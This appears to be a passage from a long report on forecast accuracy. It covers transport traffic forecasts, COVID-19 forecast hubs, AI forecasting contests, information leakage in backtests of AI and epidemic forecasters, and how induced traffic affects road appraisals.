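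Optimism and misrepresentation are the hardest to tell apart, because sincere and deliberate overestimates look the same in a table of errors. Bain's slides list optimism bias, followed by strategic misrepresentation in brackets with two question marks. Records of forecasters' private beliefs would help distinguish the two. American public transport forecasts have become more accurate over time, and analysts partly credit closer scrutiny, but scrutiny could have reduced either optimism or misrepresentation.

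### Reference class forecasting

Planners can correct for a bias without knowing its cause. In reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg proposed for projects with large uncertainties, they collect the errors in forecasts for similar past projects and use them to adjust the new forecast. Suppose a model predicts 50,000 vehicles a day for a toll road. Traffic on similar roads averaged 77 percent of forecast, so a better central estimate is 38,500. If the errors follow a bell curve with Bain's standard deviation, an 80 percent interval runs from about 22,000 to 55,000. If the road needs 45,000 vehicles a day to repay its loans, it has roughly a three-in-ten chance of attracting that many, even though the original forecast was higher.

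Hoque developed a more detailed version that estimates percentiles of traffic directly, using past errors and features such as the type of road and how far ahead the forecast is. Planners then check whether the resulting range includes a traffic level that would change their decision, such as one that would require another lane.

Reference class forecasting depends on past cases that still resemble the present, and in transport they sometimes haven't. On roads that opened in the 1990s, traffic averaged 15 percent above forecast. A planner who used those roads as the reference class would have raised later forecasts just before traffic began to fall short of them. The change roughly followed driving per person, which grew through the 1980s and 1990s and then levelled off. The method may also create a bad incentive, because a promoter who expects officials to cut a forecast by 23 percent can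 inflate it beforehand.

### What the COVID-19 Forecast Hub found

Epidemic forecasters have a much better archive than road planners, because the hubs store every forecast before the outcome occurs. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models that predicted weekly deaths in the United States between April 2020 and October 2021. They compared each with a naive baseline, which used last week's deaths as its central forecast for each of the next four weeks. Eighteen of the 28 had a better (lower) weighted interval score than the baseline.

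The ensemble did best overall, with 39 percent less error than the baseline. It ranked first on individual forecasts less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. One would expect this from a combination of many models, and it suits a health agency that can't tell in advance which team will forecast well in a given month. Most single models were overconfident. Three of them gave 95 percent intervals that contained the outcome less than half the time, while the ensemble's intervals did so 90 percent of the time.

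The forecasts were worse when they mattered most. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time. But Cramer and colleagues caution against scoring models only on turning points, because that would reward a model that predicts a sharp turn every week.

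Forecasts of cases were less reliable than forecasts of deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined 9.7 million case forecasts and found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. While the winter, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the 95 percent intervals contained the reported number less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. For the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the ensemble's 95 percent interval in most places, even one week ahead.

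The difference probably arises because deaths follow cases by some weeks, so forecasters can use recent case counts to predict deaths but have no similar early signal for cases. In addition, very few of the case models allowed for people changing their behaviour. Forecasts for other countries had similar trouble. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the ensemble's case forecasts failed to beat a simple baseline three and four weeks ahead. The forecasts in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred.

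These forecasts looked better on their average score than they did in November 2020. Any contest that reports a single average, including contests for AI systems, can hide the same weakness.

### How AI systems score now

The machine-written ensemble that topped the American hubs in the winter of 2025–26 was tested this way. Language models that answer general questions compete in separate contests. In one, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots don't see the professionals' answers.

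Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points is therefore about the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 70 percent and 57 percent. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 70 and 69.8 percent.

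If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. But the samples are too small to prove the teams equal. According to Metaculus, the spring result, based on 99 shared questions, was compatible with anything from a lead of nearly five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the summer. Adding more bots to the team made it worse. All 274 together trailed the professionals by 12 points, which suggests that an ensemble gains little from members that are bad at the task.

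Other contests have had similar results. In 2025, Robert de Neufville argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he wrote that they were now close. At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with one of the companies competing. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

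The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, and finds that the two groups perform about equally well on its benchmark. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the two groups did not answer the same questions at the same time.

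*The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, applies the sort of baseline that the COVID-19 evaluations used. For some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Market prices are hard to beat, so this result doesn't show that the AI systems lack skill. But a transport department has no market price for traffic in 2045, so it needs to know how well a system forecasts without one.

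### From next month to 2045

The questions in these contests resolve quickly. Those in the spring contest had answers by May 2026, and a typical one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice over three months but may be poor advice over 25 years. Even over the shorter periods in the road data, forecasters who extrapolated from past traffic counts missed by 22.2 percent on average, compared with 16.9 percent for those who used regional travel models.

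Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they are made. COVID-19 death forecasts had about 76 percent more error at four weeks than at one, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state had roughly three to four times as much error at that range as at one week. Road forecasts made five or more years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones. We can't extrapolate these figures to 25 years, because the causes of error change. For traffic, they shift from weather and roadworks next month to where people live and what they drive in 2045.

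The road studies are less useful here than they seem. They mostly compare forecasts with traffic in a road's first year or so, but planners often justify a road by the traffic expected 20 years after opening. The 1,291 roads are also not independent tests, because a single recession lowered traffic on hundreds of them at once. Similarly, a hundred forecasting questions from one spring are not independent, because the same news affects many of them.

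Past errors are also a weaker guide to future ones for AI systems than for travel models. The four-step travel model has changed little, so planners can still learn something about the next forecast from its old errors. But developers replace language models every few months. By the time anyone can check a forecast for 2045, the system that made it will have been out of use for years, and its successor may be better or may fail in new ways.

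Short-horizon scores are still useful. If a system can't predict next year's traffic, it shouldn't be used to advise on 2045. One whose intervals have proved well calibrated over five years deserves more trust than an untested one. Such a test would be fairly easy to arrange. Hoque and colleagues' archive also holds forecasts for 1,320 projects that had not opened when they finished their analysis. For any still under construction, a transport department could ask an AI system for its own forecast with an 80 percent interval, record it alongside the agency's original forecast, and score both when the road opens. Roads that have opened since would make a weaker test, because the system may already have seen the traffic counts.

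## Backtests and leaked information

Researchers usually test a new forecasting system with a backtest, in which it forecasts a period whose outcome is already known. A backtest can take hours, while a test on future events takes months or years. But the result is fair only if the system works from what a forecaster could have known at the time. Leakage is information that reaches a model in a test but would not have reached it in real use.

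### How information leaks

Training data are the most obvious source of leaks. Developers publish a cutoff date for each language model, and testers often assume that the model has no information about later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that these dates are a guide for users, not a guarantee. They took a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 and asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

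Many forecasting systems also search the web, and testers set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. This often fails, because publishers update pages without changing the date on them. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to the first nine months of 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Such pages may really be old, but a present-day search engine can rank them highly because of what happened later, and checking their dates won't detect this leak.

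The choice of questions can also give away answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. If it appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set and at least 10 percent in another had this flaw.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event are worse. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. To measure the problem, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions and gave it no news. It got up to 80 percent of four-choice questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so it must have been picking up clues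 in the wording. They have no proof that any published system owes its score to such shortcuts, but they argue that a high score is hard to trust while the shortcuts are there.

Finally, the data may change after the forecast date. In 2002 Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest of a stock-picking program on those databases would use earnings figures that no investor had seen in 2000.

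### The COVID-19 backtest

Health agencies correct their counts too, because some hospitals report late and others reclassify cases. Suppose a state's hospitals admit 150 COVID-19 patients in a week, but the published count is 100 when forecasts are due. A forecaster who expects little change predicts 100 for the following week. Someone who tests the same method on the same week a few months later starts from the corrected count and predicts 150. If hospitals admit 155 patients the following week, the first forecast is off by 55 and the second by 5.

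A well-known test of Google's system for writing forecasting software had this problem. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which Nature published in May 2026, describes a "rigorous retrospective study" of the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, the system searched up to 2,000 candidate programs and selected one using the preceding six weeks of data. That program forecast hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The system's mean weighted interval score, on which lower is better, was 25.9, 11 percent below the CDC hub ensemble's 29.1.

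The teams behind the ensemble filed their forecasts during the season, using whatever counts were available that week. Google's system used the counts as they stood on 1 May 2025, after many corrections. The methods section discloses this and says the study ignored any differences between those counts and the data available at the time.

Bracher and Funk obtained the replication materials from Google's team. They sorted the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the CDC later revised the last count available to forecasters.

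| Later change in the last count | Share of state-weeks | AI score divided by ensemble score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

The AI system and the ensemble scored about the same where later corrections hardly changed the count. Where corrections changed it by more than a quarter, the AI system's score was 31 percent better. The nine state-weeks with the largest corrections accounted for 20 percent of the total gain, with mean scores of 88 for the AI system and 189 for the ensemble (lower is better). A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28 percent of the gain, and counts from the holiday season are especially prone to correction.

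Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. That may be slightly too strong, because the AI system still leads by 7 percent when the most heavily corrected state-weeks are excluded, though many of the remaining counts also changed somewhat. The two systems were level where the count was corrected by less than 1 percent, and also where it changed by no more than one admission. Corrections under 1 percent should be more common where counts are large, while changes of at most one admission probably come mostly from small states. It is therefore unlikely that both groups just happened to be so easy that any two good forecasts would tie. Rerunning the system on each week's original counts would settle the matter.

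The leak may also have affected which programs the system selected. A program that relies heavily on the latest count will do well if that count is already correct and badly if it isn't. So a search that scores thousands of programs on corrected data will tend to favour some that would do badly in real use.

The same study reports that 14 of more than 30 candidate AI-written models beat the ensemble. That comparison covered only three weeks of forecasts, from April 2025. With so little data, some of the 14 probably won by luck.

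### The test in real time

Google entered the revised system in the CDC's hubs in the winter of 2025–26. Its forecasts could not benefit from later corrections, because they were filed before those corrections were made. Google Research (2026) reports that the team filed its flu forecasts every week from November. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors, so Google's own account is not the only evidence that it took part.

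Martinson and colleagues found that the new system matched or beat the CDC ensembles, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that it had the best season average for all three diseases. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, was a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper. In April the RSV result still depended on Google's internal analysis, because RSV had no public leaderboard. Both are reasons for outsiders to repeat the scoring from the hubs' archives. Bracher and Funk, who had good reason to look for faults, call the real-time performance convincing.

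The real-time result doesn't confirm the 11 percent figure, because that figure came from a different season and from a system that picked one program for each period instead of combining many. The size of the lead isn't comparable either, because Google Research ranked the new forecasts on the logarithm of the counts. On that scale, a forecast that is 10 percent too high adds about the same error in Wyoming as in California. In the earlier study, errors in states with many patients counted for more.

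The leak in the backtest is also not evidence against the later system. Where little information could leak, the earlier version tied with the ensemble, which is impressive for a program that no epidemiologist wrote.

A flu model that does well one season may not do well the next. In the CDC's flu contest, the model that Lemaitre and Lessler describe ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and first of 36 the next season, measured by its average weighted interval score. Measured against a simple baseline, it ranked only 11th in 2024–25. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that models' performance varied by season and that no single type consistently did best, while the CDC's ensemble ranked among the top performers. Google's season at the top is therefore good evidence that its system can compete with the ensemble, but weaker evidence that it will win again next winter.

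### Measuring leakage in language models

Epidemiologists can look up an old count, but finding out what a language model learned in training is much harder. Researchers usually compare the model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if it did better on the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. The paper uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

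One study tested five leading models on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not be in the training data. Relative to the crowd's forecasts, four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 points. They did better because a model's information is fresher just after its cutoff than a year later. This advantage is legitimate, although an auditor would have suspected leakage.

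A backtest alone can't separate the two effects, because

measured error = honest error − benefit from leakage

and the test reveals only the left-hand side. If a model's average error before its cutoff is 0.15, its honest error could be 0.15 with no leakage or 0.25 with a leakage benefit of 0.10. Adding more questions doesn't help. For the same reason, similar scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is clean.

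Even a little leakage can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that without leakage a model would have given an event a 40 percent chance, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.6² = 0.36. If leaked news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error, which is 51 percent when w is 0.3. If the forecast without leakage had been 90 percent, the error would have been only 0.01, leaving little to remove. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on events that were hard to foresee, which are often the ones officials most need help with.

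To test this reasoning with a deliberate leak, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open-weight Qwen model on the same text, except that one copy's news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions gave the outcomes and the other's omitted them. A single article improved the first copy's score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula had predicted a larger improvement.

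Detecting leakage in a commercial model requires an outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the model's training cutoff, because its recent information becomes outdated gradually, while its memory of outcomes ends at that date. It helps to measure the drop against another model that has no leak around the same date. On a set of coding problems with documented contamination, this method flagged GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs and at no other date.

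Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop on forecasting questions for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 when they compared them with models from other families. But when they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time, they found a drop of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The evidence for that drop is thin, with only 60 questions on one side of the date. The negative results are also weak evidence against a leak, because the first comparison could reliably detect only effects above 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and date. It could therefore have missed a drop as large as the one the second comparison found in GPT-5.5.

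### What a sound test needs

A test on past events needs the data as they stood on each forecast date. For American epidemics, researchers have built archives of old counts, so the remaining work is mostly using them correctly. Where nobody saved the original figures, they cannot be recovered. For a language model, testers can build a collection of reliably dated articles and search it with a tool that uses no later knowledge, such as simple word matching. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a tool may find much worse material than the live system's search, in which case the test will understate how well the live system works.

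The testers also need to freeze the model, its instructions and its search tools before the first forecast. Otherwise the developers can adjust the system in response to early results, and the final score will combine results from different versions. The drawback of freezing is that, after even a one-year test, a health agency may have a reliable score for a model that its supplier no longer sells. For a backtest, it is safer to use only events after the model's release than to trust its stated cutoff. Information about those events can still leak, because developers sometimes add recent facts to the standing instructions that accompany every question.

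In a prospective test, forecasters file their forecasts before the outcome exists, which removes most kinds of leakage. Bracher and Funk recommend this for any comparison with the hubs. The main drawback is the wait. A four-week hospital forecast takes a month to check, and a useful ranking takes at least a season. For a forecast of traffic in 2045, the wait is nearly two decades.

A single test period may not be enough, because one event can affect many outcomes, as the 2008 recession did on the roads. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecasting contest in which one hidden coin toss sets the chance of every event at either two in three or one in three. An honest forecaster, who can't see the coin, says 50 percent each time. One gambler always says 67 percent, and another always says 33 percent. If there are enough events, one of the gamblers will nearly always win, although neither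 knows more than the honest forecaster. In real contests, an election might affect many outcomes in the same way. Testing over several separate periods exposes the gamblers, but it means waiting several times as long for results.

Backtests are still a quick way to discard bad versions of a system, but they are becoming less useful for language models. Developers now release models sooner after the training cutoff and replace them sooner, which leaves fewer months of events that a current model can't have seen. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if developers start updating models continuously. A health agency that wants evidence about next winter's forecasts would then have to start collecting forecasts this winter.

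## Induced traffic and the responses a model leaves out

A forecast can do well in a clean prospective test and still be a poor basis for a decision, because the decision depends on what the policy would change. Road planners have argued for decades about one example, induced traffic, which is the extra driving that new road capacity brings. A travel model that leaves out induced traffic may predict the number of vehicles on a new road quite well yet greatly overstate the time the road will save.

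### How a wider road fills up

Suppose a state adds a lane to a congested highway. People respond in several ways, some within days and some over many years:

1. Route: drivers who used back roads to avoid the jam return to the highway.
2. Time: people who used to leave early to miss the peak go back to travelling in it.
3. Mode: some bus passengers and car-poolers start driving alone.
4. Destination: shoppers pass the local store and drive to a cheaper one ten miles away.
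5. New trips: people make journeys that they would previously have skipped.
6. Land use: developers build houses and offices along the highway, and people move farther from their jobs.

The economist Anthony Downs called the first three "triple convergence", and used them to explain why peak-hour jams are so hard to remove. Changes of route and time mostly move existing traffic around, while the others add to the total distance driven. Noland and Lem (2000), in *Induced Travel*, count any net increase in vehicle-miles as induced. They also describe how widening a road can leave it slower than before. If a bus company loses passengers to the new lane and cuts its services, more people drive.

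A four-step travel model needs travel times to predict where people go and whether they drive, but it calculates congestion only in the last step. Modellers therefore feed the congested times back into the earlier steps and rerun the model until the times going in roughly match the times coming out. Without this feedback, the model predicts the same trips, destinations and modes whether or not the state adds a lane, and only the routes change.

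Handy and Volker (2025), in *Induced Travel Primer*, summarize how often the models of California's regional planning agencies let travel times affect each choice.

| Response | Four-step models | Activity-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Standard | Standard |
| Mode | Common | Standard |
| Destination | Common | Standard |
| Number of trips | Rare | Standard |
| Time of departure | Rare | Standard |
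| Car ownership | Rare | Common |
| Land use | Rare | Rare |

Almost all the models take the future pattern of homes and jobs as given, so they miss the slowest response, which is a change in that pattern. Some models do link land use to transport, but they are expensive and complicated.

### How much time a lane saves

Modellers commonly estimate delay with the curve

time = free-flow time × (1 + 0.15 × (volume/capacity)^4)

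A trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road takes 20 × (1 + 0.15 × 1.2^4) = 26.2 minutes when traffic is 20 percent above the road's rated capacity. If the state then adds 10 percent to the capacity, the new travel time depends on the elasticity, which is the percentage by which traffic grows for each 1 percent of extra capacity.

| Elasticity | Change in traffic | Volume/capacity | Trip time (minutes) | Time saved |
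|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.09 | 24.2 | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | +5% | 1.15 | 25.2 | 4.0% |
| 1 | +10% | 1.20 | 26.2 | None |

If the true elasticity is 0.5 and a planner assumes zero, the traffic forecast will be about 5 percent too low. That is a very small error for a road forecast, but the planner will overstate the time saved per trip by almost 90 percent.

The new drivers also benefit. They didn't think the trip was worth making at the old travel time, so each gains between nothing and the full time saving, and economists usually count half. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred existing drivers save a total of 106 minutes, and the five new drivers gain a total of less than three minutes.

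### Early evidence

In 1994 SACTRA, a committee that advised the UK Department of Transport, compared traffic on new British roads with the forecasts. According to Noland and Lem's summary, first-year traffic averaged more than 10 percent above forecast, and traffic on the older roads that planners had hoped to relieve had risen or stayed about the same. The department replied that its forecasters had underestimated economic growth. SACTRA rejected this as the main explanation. Noland and Lem believe that induced traffic is real, but they concede that the comparison can't separate it from other forecasting errors.

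SACTRA and the transport researcher Phil Goodwin also estimated the response indirectly. Earlier studies had found that people drive 1.5 to 3 percent less when fuel becomes 10 percent more expensive. If time is valued at 6 pence a minute, 25 minutes of driving a day is worth £1.50, three times the 50 pence that Goodwin assumed drivers spend on fuel. If drivers treat time and money alike, a 10 percent cut in travel time should have three times the effect of a 10 percent cut in fuel prices, and increase driving by 4.5 to 9 percent. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't rely on traffic forecasts.

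More evidence came from roads that lost capacity. In 1998 Cairns and colleagues reviewed more than 40 cases in which authorities took road space away from cars, and found that overall traffic fell and the predicted chaos did not occur.

Mark Hansen studied 14 metropolitan areas in California over 18 years and reported in 1995 that every 10 percent of extra road capacity brought 9 percent more traffic within three or four years. Hansen and Huang's fuller study of 1997 also used county data. In simplified form, such studies estimate

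log(vehicle-miles) = region constant + year constant + e × log(lane-miles) + terms for population, income and fuel price

The region constant accounts for lasting differences between regions, and the year constant accounts for events that affected the whole state, such as a recession. Because vehicle-miles and lane-miles are both in logarithms, e is the elasticity. Hansen and Huang also included lane-miles from earlier years to allow for slow responses.

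### Cervero's objection and what followed

Environmental groups used Hansen's result to oppose road projects across the United States. In 2003 Robert Cervero, a planning researcher who had worked with Hansen, argued in the transport research magazine ACCESS that many studies overstated the effect.

Part of the objection was that governments build roads where traffic is growing, so a correlation between lanes and traffic may just reflect planners responding to demand. Around two Chicago tollways, for example, the main population growth came more than a decade before the roads. Cervero and Hansen had already tried to allow for this by estimating both effects at once for 34 California counties, and they still found substantial induced traffic. In their estimates, 10 percent more capacity went with 6 percent more traffic in the short term, and 10 percent more traffic went with 3 percent more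 capacity.

Cervero also thought that earlier studies had credited new lanes with traffic growth that came from jobs and incomes. To separate the two, Cervero followed 24 Californian freeway projects from 1980 to 1994, tracing the effect of lanes on speed, of speed on traffic, and of both on building permits within four miles of the road. Traffic grew 80 percent as much as capacity, but Cervero attributed only half of that growth to the added capacity, an elasticity of 0.4.

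Even this lower elasticity of 0.4 would remove more than a third of the time saving in the example above, which is a serious problem for a model without feedback.

To separate cause from effect, many later researchers used an "instrument", something that influenced how many roads a region has but is otherwise unrelated to how much people there drive today. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner (2011) used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, railway routes from 1898 and the routes of early explorers. For American metropolitan areas between 1983 and 2003, they found an elasticity of 1.03 over ten years. Traffic diverted from other major roads made up at most a tenth of the increase.

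In *Updating the Induced Travel Calculator*, Volker and Handy (2022) reviewed 12 studies that tried to correct for two-way causation, including Duranton and Turner's. Hymel (2019) used the years that each state's members served on transport committees in Congress, and found a long-run elasticity of 0.89 to 1.06. Garcia-López and colleagues (2020) used Roman roads to study 29 European countries, and found an elasticity of 1.21 over five years. Two studies, one of the United States and one of Spain, found much lower long-run elasticities, about 0.3, probably because they included small local streets, where an extra lane does little for speed. Without those two, the long-run estimates range from 0.77 to 1.34.

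In the four studies whose instruments Volker and Handy consider best tested, correcting for two-way causation raised the estimate. The correction should have lowered it if two-way causation had inflated the earlier results. Any single instrument is open to doubt, since a Roman road may have affected where cities grew as well as where motorways run. But instruments as different as congressional committees and Roman roads are unlikely to be biased in the same way. The evidence is therefore strong that the long-run elasticity averages close to 1 for major roads across a region. It is weaker for any particular road, and Volker and Handy found too little research to justify separate figures for congested and uncongested places.

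Cervero is still right that the existence of induced traffic doesn't settle whether a government should build a road. Induced traffic reduces the time the road saves, but people presumably value the extra trips they make.

### How planners handled the evidence

Planners were slow to use this research. *Environmental Reviews Fail to Accurately Analyze Induced Vehicle Travel* (Volker, Lee and Handy, 2021) examined the environmental documents for five highway expansions in California. Two did not discuss induced traffic. The other three gave estimates lower than those from the researchers' own calculator, two of them by a factor of about ten. Detailed analysis of the effect appeared only in replies to comments on the original analysis.

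The calculator multiplies the percentage increase in a region's lane-miles by an elasticity from published studies, so Volker and colleagues were comparing estimates with other estimates. The gap shows that the documents were far out of line with the research, but not how wrong each document was about its own road. In 2020 the state transport department, Caltrans, recommended the calculator for projects within its scope, alone or as a check on a travel model.

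How modellers run a good model also matters. In *Sensitivity Testing of Induced Highway Travel*, Rodier, Gibb and Zhang (2025) added lanes to congested parts of a downtown highway corridor in Sacramento's activity-based model. The model produced an elasticity of 0.98, in line with the research. In an earlier test, the regional agency added capacity throughout the region and got an elasticity of only 0.1. Many of the expanded roads weren't congested, and the model has no land-use response.

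Rodier and colleagues then cut the rounds of feedback from three to one, and the elasticity on the congested corridor fell from 0.98 to 0.09. According to a 2007 review they cite, most models that agencies used at the time ran only one or two rounds.

Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand (2012), in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand*, examined how leaving out induced traffic affects a cost-benefit result. They had a consultancy appraise Nordhavnsvej, a planned road of about a mile in a congested part of Copenhagen, using two versions of the same model. One version let drivers change only their route, while the other also let them change their mode of travel, their destination and how often they travelled.

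| | Only routes change | Other short-term responses included |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per day on the road | 21,740 | 22,820 |
| Time savings (million kroner) | 4,589 | 2,749 |
| Change in CO2, opening year (tonnes) | −897 | +1,525 |
| Benefits minus costs (million kroner) | 2,157 | 403 |

Five percent more traffic reduced the value of the time savings by 40 percent and turned a cut in emissions into an increase. The road still passed the test, but by a much smaller margin. Neither version included changes in land use.

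The effect depends more on congestion than on the amount of induced traffic. On a planned motorway in a less crowded area outside Copenhagen, including induced traffic raised the traffic forecast by 10 to 11 percent but reduced the time savings by only 2.7 percent, because the road had room for the extra cars. The 2.7 percent figure covers only the first year, and the extra traffic would fill the motorway sooner.

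Some officials left induced traffic out because they thought it was too small to matter, while others were selective about when to include it. A Danish member of parliament told Næss and colleagues that politicians had insisted on including it for the Fehmarn Belt link, a toll-financed project whose finances would have failed without it, but had been less keen to include it in the environmental assessment.

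### The road that nobody built

The benefit of a road is the difference between two forecasts, one with the road and one without it, so

error in the benefit = error in the build forecast − error in the no-build forecast

Defenders of travel models can fairly say that an error common to both forecasts, such as an overestimate of population growth, cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But the two errors must be nearly equal, because the difference between the forecasts is usually small compared with the totals. With three rounds of feedback, the Sacramento model put daily driving at 59.07 million miles without the new lanes and 59.71 million with them. With one round, the totals were 3.92 million and 3.35 million miles higher. Those errors were only about 6 percent of the totals and mostly cancelled, but the remainder cut the lanes' estimated effect by about 90 percent, from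 0.64 million miles to 0.07 million.

Traffic counts after a road opens can reveal an error in the build forecast. The no-build forecast is harder to check, but Nicolaisen and Næss (2013), in *The (in)accuracy of travel demand forecasts*, did so using 35 Danish and British projects that governments had postponed, abandoned or not yet opened by the forecast year. Traffic without the new road was on average 7 percent below the no-build forecast. Nicolaisen and Næss suspect that forecasters applied a fixed rate of growth and ignored how congestion discourages driving. Another possible reason is that governments are more likely to postpone a road if traffic is growing slowly, in which case the average overestimate for all planned roads would be smaller.

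An error of this size can make a project appear to save time when it saves none. In the earlier example of the 20-minute trip, if the true elasticity is 1, the trip takes 26.2 minutes with or without the extra capacity. If the planners forecast the build case perfectly but overestimate no-build traffic by the amount that Nicolaisen and Næss found, their forecast for the no-build trip is 28.3 minutes, so they predict a saving of 2.1 minutes. When the road opens, the traffic and travel times match the forecast exactly, even though the project has saved nobody any time.

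A dispute over the M25, London's orbital motorway, concerned the same comparison. In 2014 the authorities opened a fourth lane in each direction on a 16-mile stretch. According to National Highways' *M25 junctions 23 to 27 all lane running five-year post-opening project evaluation*, weekday traffic rose by 22 percent between 2012 and 2019, and journey times were similar or slightly worse. Metz (2021), in *Economic benefits of road widening*, found no increase in speed beyond the first year. In *Modelling of M25 scheme was seriously in error*, Metz (2021) reports two critics' reply that the proper comparison is with what would have happened without the scheme, which only the model can estimate.

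The critics were right about the comparison, but a model isn't the only source of evidence on it. Traffic on the country's main motorways grew by 12 percent over the same years, which suggests that the fourth lane added roughly 9 percent to traffic on this stretch. The true figure may be higher, since congestion would probably have held back growth on a three-lane M25.

National Highways defends the scheme by arguing that three lanes would have carried the 2019 traffic more slowly. That is surely true, but the fourth lane attracted some of that traffic. The fair comparison is with three lanes carrying only the traffic they would have attracted.

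### What an AI system can learn from past traffic

Agencies usually validate a travel model by checking that it reproduces current travel, as Kim and colleagues describe. An AI system trained on past counts might well do better than a travel model on this test. But the test measures how well a system predicts the level of traffic, while the case for a road depends on the effect of building it.

Suppose a transport department trains a system on 20 years of traffic counts and a record of which roads the department widened. Its planners chose the roads where they expected the most growth. Traffic on those roads grew by 30 percent in the ten years after widening, and would have grown by 20 percent without it. Traffic on all other roads grew by 10 percent. The system learns to predict 30 percent for widened roads and 10 percent for the rest. As long as planners keep choosing roads the same way,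 both predictions will be correct, in backtests and prospective tests. But an official who uses the difference between them to estimate how much traffic widening adds will get 20 percentage points, twice the true effect.

This is Cervero's problem of cause and effect again, and more counts of the same kind won't solve it. It would help to give the system the information planners used to choose the roads, such as building permits, or to include roads widened for reasons unrelated to traffic.

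Records of past use also omit the people who stayed away. If a hospital buys a second scanner and the waiting time falls, doctors may start referring patients they would once have treated without a scan. A system trained on the number of past scans has no data on those patients. It could learn something about them if waiting times had risen and fallen before, but only within the range of those past waiting times.

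When a city considers its first congestion charge, its own records contain no examples of one. The system has to use evidence from other cities or from a similar change, much as SACTRA used evidence on fuel prices. That can be reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about how similar the two cases are, which no one can criticize until it is stated.

A language model may have an advantage here because its training text probably includes research on induced traffic. If it applied an elasticity of about 1, its estimate would be about as good as the one from California's calculator. But its training text may also include many environmental documents that leave out the effect.

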